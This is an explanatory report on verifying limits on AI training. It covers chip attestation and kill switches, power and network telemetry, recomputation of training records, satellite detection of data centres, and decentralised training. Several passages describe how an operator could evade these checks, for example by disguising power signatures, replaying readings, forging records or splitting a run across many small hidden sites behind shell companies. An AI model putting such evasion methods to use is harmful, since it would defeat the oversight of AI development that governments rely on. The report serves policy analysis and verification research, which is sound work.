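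Nvidia's public objections in 2025 were mainly about security. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", it wrote, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). It argued that backdoors and kill switches, which let someone else disable a chip, would give hackers a way in. This argument is strong against kill switches but weak against delay checks, which only require the chip to sign a random number. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the act, adds that the checks wouldn't reveal what a chip is computing and would collect far less data than Nvidia already gathers about its customers' chips. Any new firmware could still contain mistakes that an attacker might use.

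Foreign buyers may object to even secure checks. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether tracking mechanisms would preserve global trust in American technology. A German or Malaysian cloud company could reasonably dislike having to send its supplier data about its operations when its US competitors don't. These objections matter most among honest buyers with a real alternative, such as Huawei's chips, but so far few have one that is as good. Some buyers may even welcome the checks. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new rules were "another hurdle" but that his company would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval.

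Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. This would prevent smugglers from disconnecting a chip and continuing to use it, if the chip also could not work offline. It would also let someone else disable a customer's chips, which is what Nvidia objected to in 2025.

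## Checking what a known data centre is computing

An inspector can't see what a chip is computing, even when every chip is where its owner says it is. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that an inspector at an AI data centre would find no such physical trace of a prohibited computation. A site that finished a forbidden training run last week looks the same as one that has only been answering customers' questions.

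The most direct method is to examine the code and weights, and the EU's AI Office can demand access to both. Companies guard these closely, and rival governments would do so even more, so researchers have looked for methods that reveal less. Four of these methods apply to a data centre that its operator has declared.

| Method | Input | What an inspector learns | Main weakness | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
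| Cloud billing and usage records | Customer, number of chips, hours | The most computation the customer can have done | Says nothing about the purpose | Cloud companies already keep the records |
| Power and network measurements | Readings from chips, meters or cables | Whether the chips are probably training | Can't identify the model; operators can disguise the work at a cost | Laboratory tests and simulations |
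| Partial recomputation | Saved weights, training data and settings | Whether a declared training record is true | Forged records, and training left out of the record | Prototypes on small models |
| Chips that attest to, log or limit their use | Signed reports from the chip | Which program ran, or how much computation it did | Flaws in the chip's own security | Basic attestation in use; the rest mostly proposals |

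### Bills and usage records

A cloud provider has to know how many chips each customer rented and for how long in order to bill them. An inspector can use this information to calculate an upper limit on a customer's training compute. For example, 5,000 H100s running nonstop for 90 days and using only 8-bit numbers could perform at most about 7.7 × 10^25 operations, so the inspector can tell from the bill alone that the customer didn't reach 10^26 operations with those chips. For 20,000 H100s the limit is 3.1 × 10^26, and the inspector would need other evidence to tell whether the customer reached 10^26.

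This check reveals no code or data, but it also reveals very little about what a customer is computing. A customer would get the same bill for one large training run, a hundred small ones or a busy chatbot. A customer could also split a run between several providers so that no single bill looks large. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites an argument that providers could still detect such splitting, but only if each of them can tell which of its customers are training models. Google and Meta own their data centres, so no outside provider keeps these records for their own models.

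### Recognising training from power and network traffic

Training a large model makes a data centre's power draw rise and fall about once a second. The chips draw a lot of power while they calculate, then less while they exchange results before the next step. Power draw is less regular when a model is serving users, because requests arrive and finish at different times. Training also updates the model's weights, which serving users does not involve, and this step leaves a recognisable trace.

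In 2026, researchers tested three places to measure signs of what a data centre is computing. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, and sampled them once a second. Gargiulo and Kulp (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 chip and sampled it 10 million times a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026) simulated a meter on the supply to a whole data centre and wrote software that follows the training rhythm as it speeds up or slows down.

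| Study | Scale | Main result | Burden on the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight chips at once; 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy at telling training from other work | No measurable slowdown |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200; 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and non-AI work | A probe on the power cable |
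| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data only | At least 96% of training runs detected within five minutes, with 1% false alarms | A meter on the supply |

Even when a classifier is 98% accurate, most of its alarms can be false if hidden training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that was not hidden training. If an inspector used it to monitor 10,000 jobs, of which 100 were hidden training runs, it would catch about 99 of them but also raise about 300 false alarms. About three quarters of the alarms would be false, so the inspector would need a second method to follow them up.

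An operator can also try to disguise training as something else. The accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's method fell to between 43% and 87% against the hardest disguises. But disguising training makes it less efficient. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the most effective disguise still failed to hide 87% of runs over a full day. In a small training experiment, it also needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. A frontier developer using it would need almost twice as many chips or almost twice as much time.

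Who controls the readings matters as much as how accurate they are. A chip's built-in readings pass through software that the data centre's operator runs, so a dishonest operator could replay old readings. A cloud customer normally can't do this, so built-in readings are a good way for a provider to check its customers. An inspector who doesn't trust the operator would do better with a separate meter. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that the meter would have to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. That is a modest specification, but nobody can be confident in it until it has been tested on a real cluster of thousands of chips.

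Power readings also can't identify a model. If a company has declared a training run, the rhythm of its power use would look much the same whether it was training the declared model or a different one. The method is therefore most useful at a site whose operator claims to do only inference, though other workloads with a regular rhythm can be mistaken for training there. It would not show whether a Chinese customer in Japan qualifies for the US exception for recommender systems, because running a recommender system and running a chatbot are both inference.

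Monitoring network traffic could fill part of this gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes devices that record a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. An analyst would then check whether the traffic fits the work the operator declared. The paper lists both the devices and the analysis as unsolved research problems.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes tapping every cable that connects the cluster to the outside world. The taps would compute a hash of all the data that passes, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later pick a fingerprint and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. An operator could still train a secret model inside the cluster,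 but would find it hard to send the model out through those cables without leaving a fingerprint it might have to explain.

### Recomputing part of a training run

A developer can declare how it trained a model, and an inspector can repeat enough of the training to check whether the declaration is true. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the most detailed early version of this idea. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. The method has six steps.

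1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip pauses the work and copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding. The owner stores the copy, while the chip keeps a hash that the owner can't change.
2. The developer keeps a record of the run, containing the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals. These copies are called checkpoints. The inspector receives only hashes of the record, which prevent the developer from changing it later.
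3. The inspector visits a random sample of chips, checks their serial numbers, looks for tampering and collects the stored hashes. For each one, the developer must identify a training run that produced those weights.
4. The inspector randomly selects segments of the run, each lying between two neighbouring checkpoints.
5. The developer loads the first checkpoint of each selected segment onto a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides have approved and that has no outside connection. The cluster repeats the training steps on the recorded data.
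6. The cluster compares the weights it ends up with to those in the next checkpoint, and reports whether they match. It can also check whether the run obeyed the rules, for instance by adding up its training compute.

The inspector never sees the data or the weights, only the results of the checks.

The comparison in the last step can't require an exact match. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the order can vary between types of chip, and even between two runs on the same chip. Shavit, following earlier work by Jia and colleagues on "proof of learning", therefore accepts a segment if

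**‖recorded weights − recomputed weights‖ < ε**

The left side is the overall distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is the tolerance. If the tolerance is too small, honest developers fail, and if it is too large, dishonest ones can make changes without failing. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) sets the tolerance according to the number format, since 16-bit numbers need more rounding than 32-bit ones. *SciCheck* (2026) divides the distance by how far the weights moved during the segment, so a difference that would be trivial when the model is changing quickly can still count when it is barely changing. Short segments also help, because small differences grow as training continues.

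### How many segments to check

Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false. A randomly chosen segment is honest with probability 1 − f, so the chance that all n chosen segments are honest is (1 − f)^n. The inspector finds at least one false segment with probability

**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n**

If 5% of the segments are false and the inspector checks 60, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. This chance hardly depends on the length of the whole run.

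| Share of segments that are false | 60 checked | 300 checked | 3,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 45% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% | 95% |

Sampling reduces the computation needed for the check. If a developer divides a run of 10^26 operations into 10,000 equal segments, recomputing 60 of them takes 6 × 10^23 operations, or 0.6% of the original work. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s could do this in about 18 days at 40% utilisation, while repeating the whole run would take it eight years. Shavit thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

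Storage is a bigger problem. Each checkpoint of a large model can take terabytes, so 10,000 of them would need at least 10,000 terabytes. *SciCheck* reduces the storage needed by drawing segments during training. At the end of each pass through the data, the developer publishes a hash covering all the checkpoints from that pass. A public source of randomness then determines which segments the verifier will check, and the developer can delete the checkpoints for the rest. The selection comes after the hash because a developer that knew it in advance could compute only those segments honestly. A language model may go through most of its data only once, so its developer would probably have to draw segments more than once per pass.

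The formula also assumes that recomputation always exposes a false segment. If it did so only half the time, the 95% in the first row would fall to 78%. Random sampling is also poor at finding a brief deception. If one segment in 10,000 is false, checking 60 gives a 0.6% chance of finding it. The random snapshots on the chips are meant to cover this case. If the developer left a long period of training out of the record, some snapshots would match nothing in the record.

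### What the scheme takes for granted

Researchers have forged training records that passed the original proof-of-learning checks. Forgery is harder to detect in the case Shavit considers, because a developer hiding a forbidden run knows the true record and might use more computing power on the forgery than on the run. He suggests making developers commit to their settings and data before training starts, when they can't know what the snapshots will contain. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret. He left finding a provably secure method as an open problem.

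Committing to the data in advance is particularly difficult in reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own training data during training. This matters more now than in 2023, because developers use reinforcement learning heavily to improve reasoning. A developer could presumably commit to the data in stages, but the inspector would then also have to check how the model generated it.

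The scheme also needs chips that take snapshots reliably and that inspectors can find. It relies on a directory that tracks every chip from the factory to its current owner, and it can't rule out a violation on chips missing from that directory. When Shavit wrote, chip companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. He accepts that, because of such chips, the scheme can reliably detect only training runs above a certain size. Some declared chips would also be exempt at first, because their built-in software can't easily distinguish a neural network from a climate model.

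By Shavit's estimate, checking chips would take fewer inspectors than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. He imagined a world with 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and an agency that wanted a 90% chance of catching any run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. The agency would have to inspect about 232,000 chips a year, which would take about 232 inspectors if each could check 1,000. His imagined stock of chips is about one and a half times what chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. A run ten times as large uses more chips and leaves more snapshots, so the agency could find it with about a tenth as many inspections.

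### Trials of verifiable training

The most practical trial so far comes from research on scientific reproducibility. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software meant to let readers of a paper check which data went into a model without training it again. The software records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random 1% of updates. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it detected almost every attempt to add, remove or swap enough training data to affect the model's behaviour. At 2 billion parameters, it made training take up to 19% longer and use up to 11% more memory.

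Those figures are encouraging for a university laboratory, but nobody has shown whether the 19% overhead would stay the same at a frontier developer's scale. Liu and Sharma trained on two GPUs, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about 200 times as many parameters as their largest model. If the overhead did stay the same, it would add about $190 million to a billion-dollar training run. Their fast version also assumes that developers can't alter a disguised program running on their own machines. That safeguard may be enough to deter someone from cheating in a paper, but a government checking a rival could not rely on it.

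A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof could remove the inspector's need for a trusted cluster. It lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove that every training step used the promised data and weights, and others that prove a trained model reaches a claimed score on questions an auditor chose.

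The obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs require. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove one update of a model with 10 million parameters, and a full training run has many thousands of updates to a much larger model. *OVIG* (2026), which compares the approaches, describes current proof systems as still computationally demanding and difficult to use for routine training of large models. Recomputation takes less computing power but needs either the developer's data or a machine that both sides trust.

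### Chips that report on themselves

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of chips, or of devices attached to them, that help enforce rules on how the chips are used. The simplest already exist, such as Nvidia's attestation service, which checks the chip and its firmware but not what the customer does with them.

In confidential computing, the chip keeps code and data in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read, runs a program both sides have approved, and signs the result. An inspector could learn that a model had passed a safety test without seeing the model, and the company wouldn't see the test questions. Nvidia's H100 has a version of this feature. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot of private safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

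The same technology could in principle produce a signed certificate for a whole training run, stating which code and data produced the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that this still needs research and development before regulators could use it on AI chips. It cites an assessment that detailed checks of this kind are "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data".

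*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate "guarantee processor" that would count operations. Each intermediate result would carry a signed receipt for the computation behind it, and the next processor would add its own work and pass the receipt on. An inspector could add up the total training compute by following the receipts back to the model's random starting weights. The EU and US thresholds depend on this total, and regulators could measure it directly instead of relying on developers' own figures. The processors would have to avoid counting the same work twice, and somebody would have to program the legal exclusions, such as compute used for safety tests.

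Such a device could also halt a run that reached a limit. That would prevent a violation instead of just recording it, but whoever controlled the limit could disable a rival's data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

All these features depend on the chip being secure against its owner, who has unlimited time alone with it. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are. They note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware. Designers can correct some flaws with new firmware, but usually can't repair the hardware after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The main argument for separate meters and network taps is that they are much cheaper to replace if someone finds a flaw, though they reveal less about the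 computation.

### Could the United States and China check each other?

A regulator can order a company in its own country to install a meter or keep a training record. But rival governments would have to agree on every check, and each would suspect the other's devices of spying on its models or sabotaging its data centres. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal scheme would let each side confirm that the other is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets.

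In July 2026, a letter from AI company employees called for tools to pace AI development. Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that verification technology would let the US and China slow down without naively trusting each other. If one government limits its developers and can't tell whether the other has done the same, it risks falling behind for nothing. Amodo has an interest in the subject, since it supplied the H200 for Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment, but the argument doesn't depend on its products.

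In September, the US government announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. Talks like these need little verification, but an agreement to limit training would need a great deal, and most of the tools for verifying one are not ready.

| Tool | Estimate of readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Relatively little preparation needed | Baker and colleagues |
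| Demonstration device for tapping a data centre's outside cables | A few months' work for a small team of engineers | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Chips that log snapshots of weights | Medium feasibility, one to five years | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Hardware-enabled mechanisms in general | Possible in principle, perhaps several years | A study cited in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* |
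| Signed certificates for whole workloads | More research and development needed, no date given | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |

These estimates measure different things. A demonstration device would need much more development before two governments that distrust each other would install it in hundreds of data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a range of one to five years, which is too wide to plan around.

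Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, because they don't expect any single tool to be enough. One layer uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices outside them: network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. To cheat, a government would have to defeat all six, for example by disguising its power use, forging its training records and keeping every engineer quiet. They believe states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but warn that determined governments could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

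Baker and colleagues suggest that the two governments make the outside devices acceptable to both sides by agreeing on a simple public design, taking apart a random sample of the finished devices, and keeping the devices off the internet. These steps are easier for a power meter than for an AI chip, which contains billions of transistors and comes from a supply chain that one side may not trust.

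*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how states might verify several possible agreements. According to IAPS's summary, the researchers made pessimistic technical and political assumptions so that their conclusions would hold up in difficult conditions. A Lawfare article that builds on their findings describes verification as possible but "not trivial".

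How hard it would be to check a data centre's computing depends on what the two governments agreed. To check a promise to use certain data centres only for inference, inspectors could start with power meters and occasional visits. To check a limit on the size of training runs, they would need records that they could recompute, or chips that count operations. Some proposals go further. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board that defines verification as also covering what a system can do and whether its developer tested it properly. To check those things, inspectors would have to test the model itself, which is the access that both governments would be most reluctant to give.

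## Hidden and scattered hardware

Meters, training records and inspections only help at data centres that inspectors know about. A developer, or a government working with one, could train a model at a large site it never declared, or spread the training over many small sites that attract no attention. Small sites are easier to hide than a large one, but their chips have to work together over slow connections, which makes ordinary training methods harder to use.

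### How analysts find a data centre

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, researchers usually start with a company announcement, local news story or social media post, then look for the site in satellite images. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, for example, they searched images of the county, found a large area of cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

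From above, an AI data centre looks like a warehouse with a lot of equipment outside. It has rows of cooling units with fans on top, a line of diesel generators for backup power, and a substation that connects it to the grid. In China the substation is often inside its own building, but the cables are still visible.

The cooling equipment also gives away the size of the site, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat:

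**power used by the computers = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. They then estimate the number of chips from the power and what is known about which chips the owner has bought.

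Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. Errors can be much larger when researchers misidentify equipment. They once mistook condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts of power, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings are a different problem because they can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious fans outside.

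Permits help correct such errors. Data centres in the US normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often includes blueprints, the address and the owner's name. But not every local government puts these documents online, and practice varies even more between countries.

In early November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 45% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the coverage at 44%, from just 86 sites. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the US, and often misses sites below 100 megawatts. Private analysts have similar tools. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts based partly on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center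 Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

All of this is much harder when the owner is hiding the site. A government looking for a secret one would have no press release to start from, but it could use sources that Epoch AI doesn't have. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) suggest infrared images, electricity data and customs records of key components. They also point out that employees, contractors or local residents might report a suspicious site. Baker and colleagues add the records of companies that supply data centres with other specialised equipment. Those records could help even if the chips were smuggled, because the site would still need transformers and cooling equipment.

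### How small a site can analysts see?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection gets harder as sites shrink. The table combines its findings with the largest run each site could complete in 100 days at 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Approximate power | Largest 100-day run | What is visible from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts or more | 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP | A large industrial site with extensive cooling plant |
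| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Cooling towers or large chillers beside an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP | Chillers like those at a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |

Analysts can reportedly still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner makes no effort to hide them. This conclusion depends heavily on one test of software that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

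Electricity records have the same weakness. Data centres, unlike most offices and shops, use a steady amount of power day and night, but so do cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the country, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts. Inspectors also need the local utility's cooperation, which a government hiding a data centre would be very unlikely to offer.

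Whether satellite detection is good enough depends on the rule's compute threshold. Training at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, and satellites might well miss a site of that size. The proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. To exceed the highest limit in 100 days, a violator would need about 290,000 H100s, and satellites would be very likely to show the site. Exceeding the lowest limit in the same time would take about 290 H100s, which fit in about 37 servers.

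### A site built to be hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten think that if the owner conceals the site, nobody could fully rule out 10,000 or even 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They also use sales to estimate an upper limit on hidden hardware. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Smuggled chips alone could make up a large part of that million.

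The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic in its plan for the US and China to slow AI development together. It estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, mainly because most are in giant data centres and sales records lead to the others, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. But the remaining 1.5% of 20 million H100-equivalents would be 300,000, enough for a 100-day training run of 10^27 FLOP if one developer could gather them all in one place.

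A hidden site needs a location and a power supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state could power 100,000 H100s without using the public grid. It also notes that some methods of finding underground construction can't distinguish a data centre from any other tunnel or bunker.

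Underwater sites are a less likely choice. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. They think a cable could easily supply the 150 to 200 megawatts the cluster would need, and that seawater would cool it well. The main difficulty is repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have about one every half hour, and nobody could reach the equipment to replace a faulty part or clean a connector.

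Underwater construction would also be conspicuous. Only about 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines, which need the same kind of pressure hull as an underwater cluster, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cable. Once the cluster was running, its heat would probably be undetectable from above except in shallow, calm water. Teague and colleagues therefore expect satellites to be most useful during construction and maintenance, and think cheating is more likely to involve an underground site or a disguised factory.

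Koopmanschap and Barten estimate what size of site might escape detection, but not for how long. The site would have to stay hidden while the owner built it and trained the model. Even developers that build openly and fast can take more than a year to turn empty land into a working data centre, and a secret project would probably be slower. Investigators would therefore have a fairly long time to notice the digging or hear from a worker. After a successful training run, however, the owner could copy the model's weights elsewhere, and finding the site would no longer prevent much.

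If governments tracked every newly made chip, which they don't yet do, the owner of hidden chips also couldn't easily replace them as they failed or became outdated. Koopmanschap and Barten note that, with such tracking, inspectors would have to search only for chips that were already hidden when an agreement began.

### Why training usually needs fast links

Someone who can't hide one large site might use many small ones. But when chips train a model together, each processes part of a batch of data. They must combine their results before starting the next batch, or their copies of the model would no longer match. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips in a single data centre exchange updates several times a second.

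Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for training a large AI model across scattered hardware. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion total parameters. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, exchanging one full update would take about eight days. The model needed roughly 235,000 updates, so training would take about 5,000 years.

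Large companies can solve the problem with their own fibre-optic cables. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby data centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a model across two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger hypothetical system of 23 sites in the eastern US, drawing 10 gigawatts altogether and joined by a 4,800-kilometre cable network. Each link would need about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but the network would cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

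Training a model across sites that each draw at least 300 megawatts wouldn't hide them, but a regulator would have to look at the sites together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) distinguishes this approach from projects in which many people train a model together over the internet. Those projects are harder for regulators because there may be no large site to find.

### Synchronising less often

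In 2023, Douillard and colleagues published DiLoCo, a way to train a model over slower links between sites. Each site separately trains a full copy of the model on different data for up to 500 steps, then sends the other sites only the total change in its parameters. The sites combine their changes, update their copies and start again. Exchanging updates once every 500 steps instead of every step reduces the traffic by a factor of 500.

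Developers can also make each message smaller by rounding the numbers from 32 bits to 8 or 4, or by sending only the largest changes. A later version of DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues, so chips spend less time waiting.

Training this way is less efficient, because each site works for a while without the others' results. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute, so the developer needs about 1.5 times as much for the same result. Epoch AI extends this trend to 10,000 sites and gets a factor of about six, but it calls the calculation naive, and nobody has shown that the trend holds that far.

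Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. Many computers can generate attempts at a problem separately, using a slightly outdated copy of the model, while a smaller group updates the parameters. Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training, trained its 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2 this way, using more than 800 computers or clusters. The machines generating attempts did four times as much computing as those updating the model. As developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, a larger share of the work can run at scattered sites.

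### The largest runs so far

By the end of December 2025, the largest completed training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. They included Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, and Nous Research's Consilience, with 40 billion. The largest frontier runs, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4, had used about a thousand times as much.

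Training INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The participating computers typically worked alone for 38 minutes, then spent seven minutes exchanging updates, so communication took about 16% of the time. The loss in quality seems to have been modest. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 performed about as well as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model that used a similar amount of compute.

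In a larger project, Covenant AI was already training a 72-billion-parameter model on its Templar network, the largest active network Epoch AI found. The network performed about 9 × 10^17 useful operations a second, equal to some 2,300 H100s at 40% utilisation. At that speed, it would take a little over four months to reach 10^25 FLOP and three and a half years to reach 10^26. A leading data centre of the time was about 300 times faster.

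The compute used in decentralised training runs grew about twentyfold a year from 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If that growth continued through 2026, the largest decentralised run would now be around 10^25 FLOP, about 1% of a frontier run of 10^27. On the same trends, decentralised projects would need about five and a half years from the end of 2025 to catch up.

Epoch AI doubts that networks of scattered computers will complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP this decade, mainly because they would struggle to attract enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins for medical research and peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second. At that speed, a training network could complete a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is twice the EU threshold but only 2% of 10^27. A network whose equipment was worth as much as Bitcoin's,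 about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But Bitcoin pays the owners of its machines, and a training project would need a similarly strong incentive.

### A run across 39 small sites

A more worrying case for regulators is a single organisation that secretly controls many small data centres. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s. The US rule on renting allows restricted companies at most 758 without a licence. With that many at each site, the organisation would need 39 sites.

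That leaves out the efficiency loss. If the loss grows with the number of sites as Epoch AI's extrapolation assumes, 39 sites would need about twice as much compute to match a single cluster. Adding sites to make up for this increases the loss further, so the organisation would end up with more than 90 sites and around 70,000 chips. Renting the chips for 100 days would cost roughly $290 million to $350 million, compared with $120 million to $145 million for the same result at one site.

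A government or a wealthy company could afford to spread its hardware across many sites to keep it secret. Each site would draw only about 1 megawatt, so satellite images would be unlikely to reveal it. The November rule counts sites together if they work as one system, but an inspector has to find the connection first.

The purchases would be easier to spot than the buildings. At $30,000 a chip, 70,000 H100s cost $2.1 billion. A single order for 758 chips would not look unusual, but chipmakers and cloud companies might notice a pattern if they compared records of who ultimately owned or controlled their customers. The organisation could make the pattern harder to spot by using shell companies and different suppliers.

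Traffic between the sites could also reveal a connection. For a model with 405 billion parameters, each site would have to upload about 400 gigabytes at every synchronisation, assuming 8-bit updates, which takes just over five minutes on a 10-gigabit line. Encryption would hide the contents, but not that dozens of sites sent similar amounts of data at about the same times. The organisation could disguise this by spreading the traffic out or adding irrelevant data. An investigator would also need the network operators' records, and some other lead to narrow down which of the many business connections to examine.

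People may be the best source of leads. One organisation has to choose the training data, distribute the software, fix faults and combine the updates, and dozens of sites need local staff. Baker and colleagues expect that an extremely decentralised network would involve many accomplices, any of whom could report it. But not all of them would need to know what they were part of, so someone who maintains 95 servers for an apparently ordinary customer may have nothing to report.

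### When fewer chips are enough

The calculations so far hold the compute needed for a given ability constant, but better methods keep reducing it. Koopmanschap and Barten identify this as one of two trends that make enforcement harder over time. The other is better hardware, which fits the same computing power into a smaller building.

They don't estimate how fast the compute requirement is falling. The next table shows why the rate matters so much. It assumes that a model with some dangerous ability first takes 10^26 FLOP to train, and lists how long it would be before smaller clusters could train an equally capable model in 100 days. The three rates are illustrations, not forecasts.

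| Compute needed after each year | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 1.6 years | 4.9 years | 8.2 years |
| A third | 1.0 years | 3.1 years | 5.2 years |
| A tenth | 0.5 years | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |

At 1,000 H100s, the site would be too small for satellites to pick out reliably. It reaches that size within five years in the slowest case here and within 18 months in the fastest. The real rate may also differ between abilities, because a method that makes a model better at programming may not improve its knowledge of biology.

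Distillation can shorten these times. A developer with a small hidden cluster could distil a larger model that somebody else trained legally. Its provider might notice and block a customer who asked for millions of answers, but couldn't do this if anyone could download the model.

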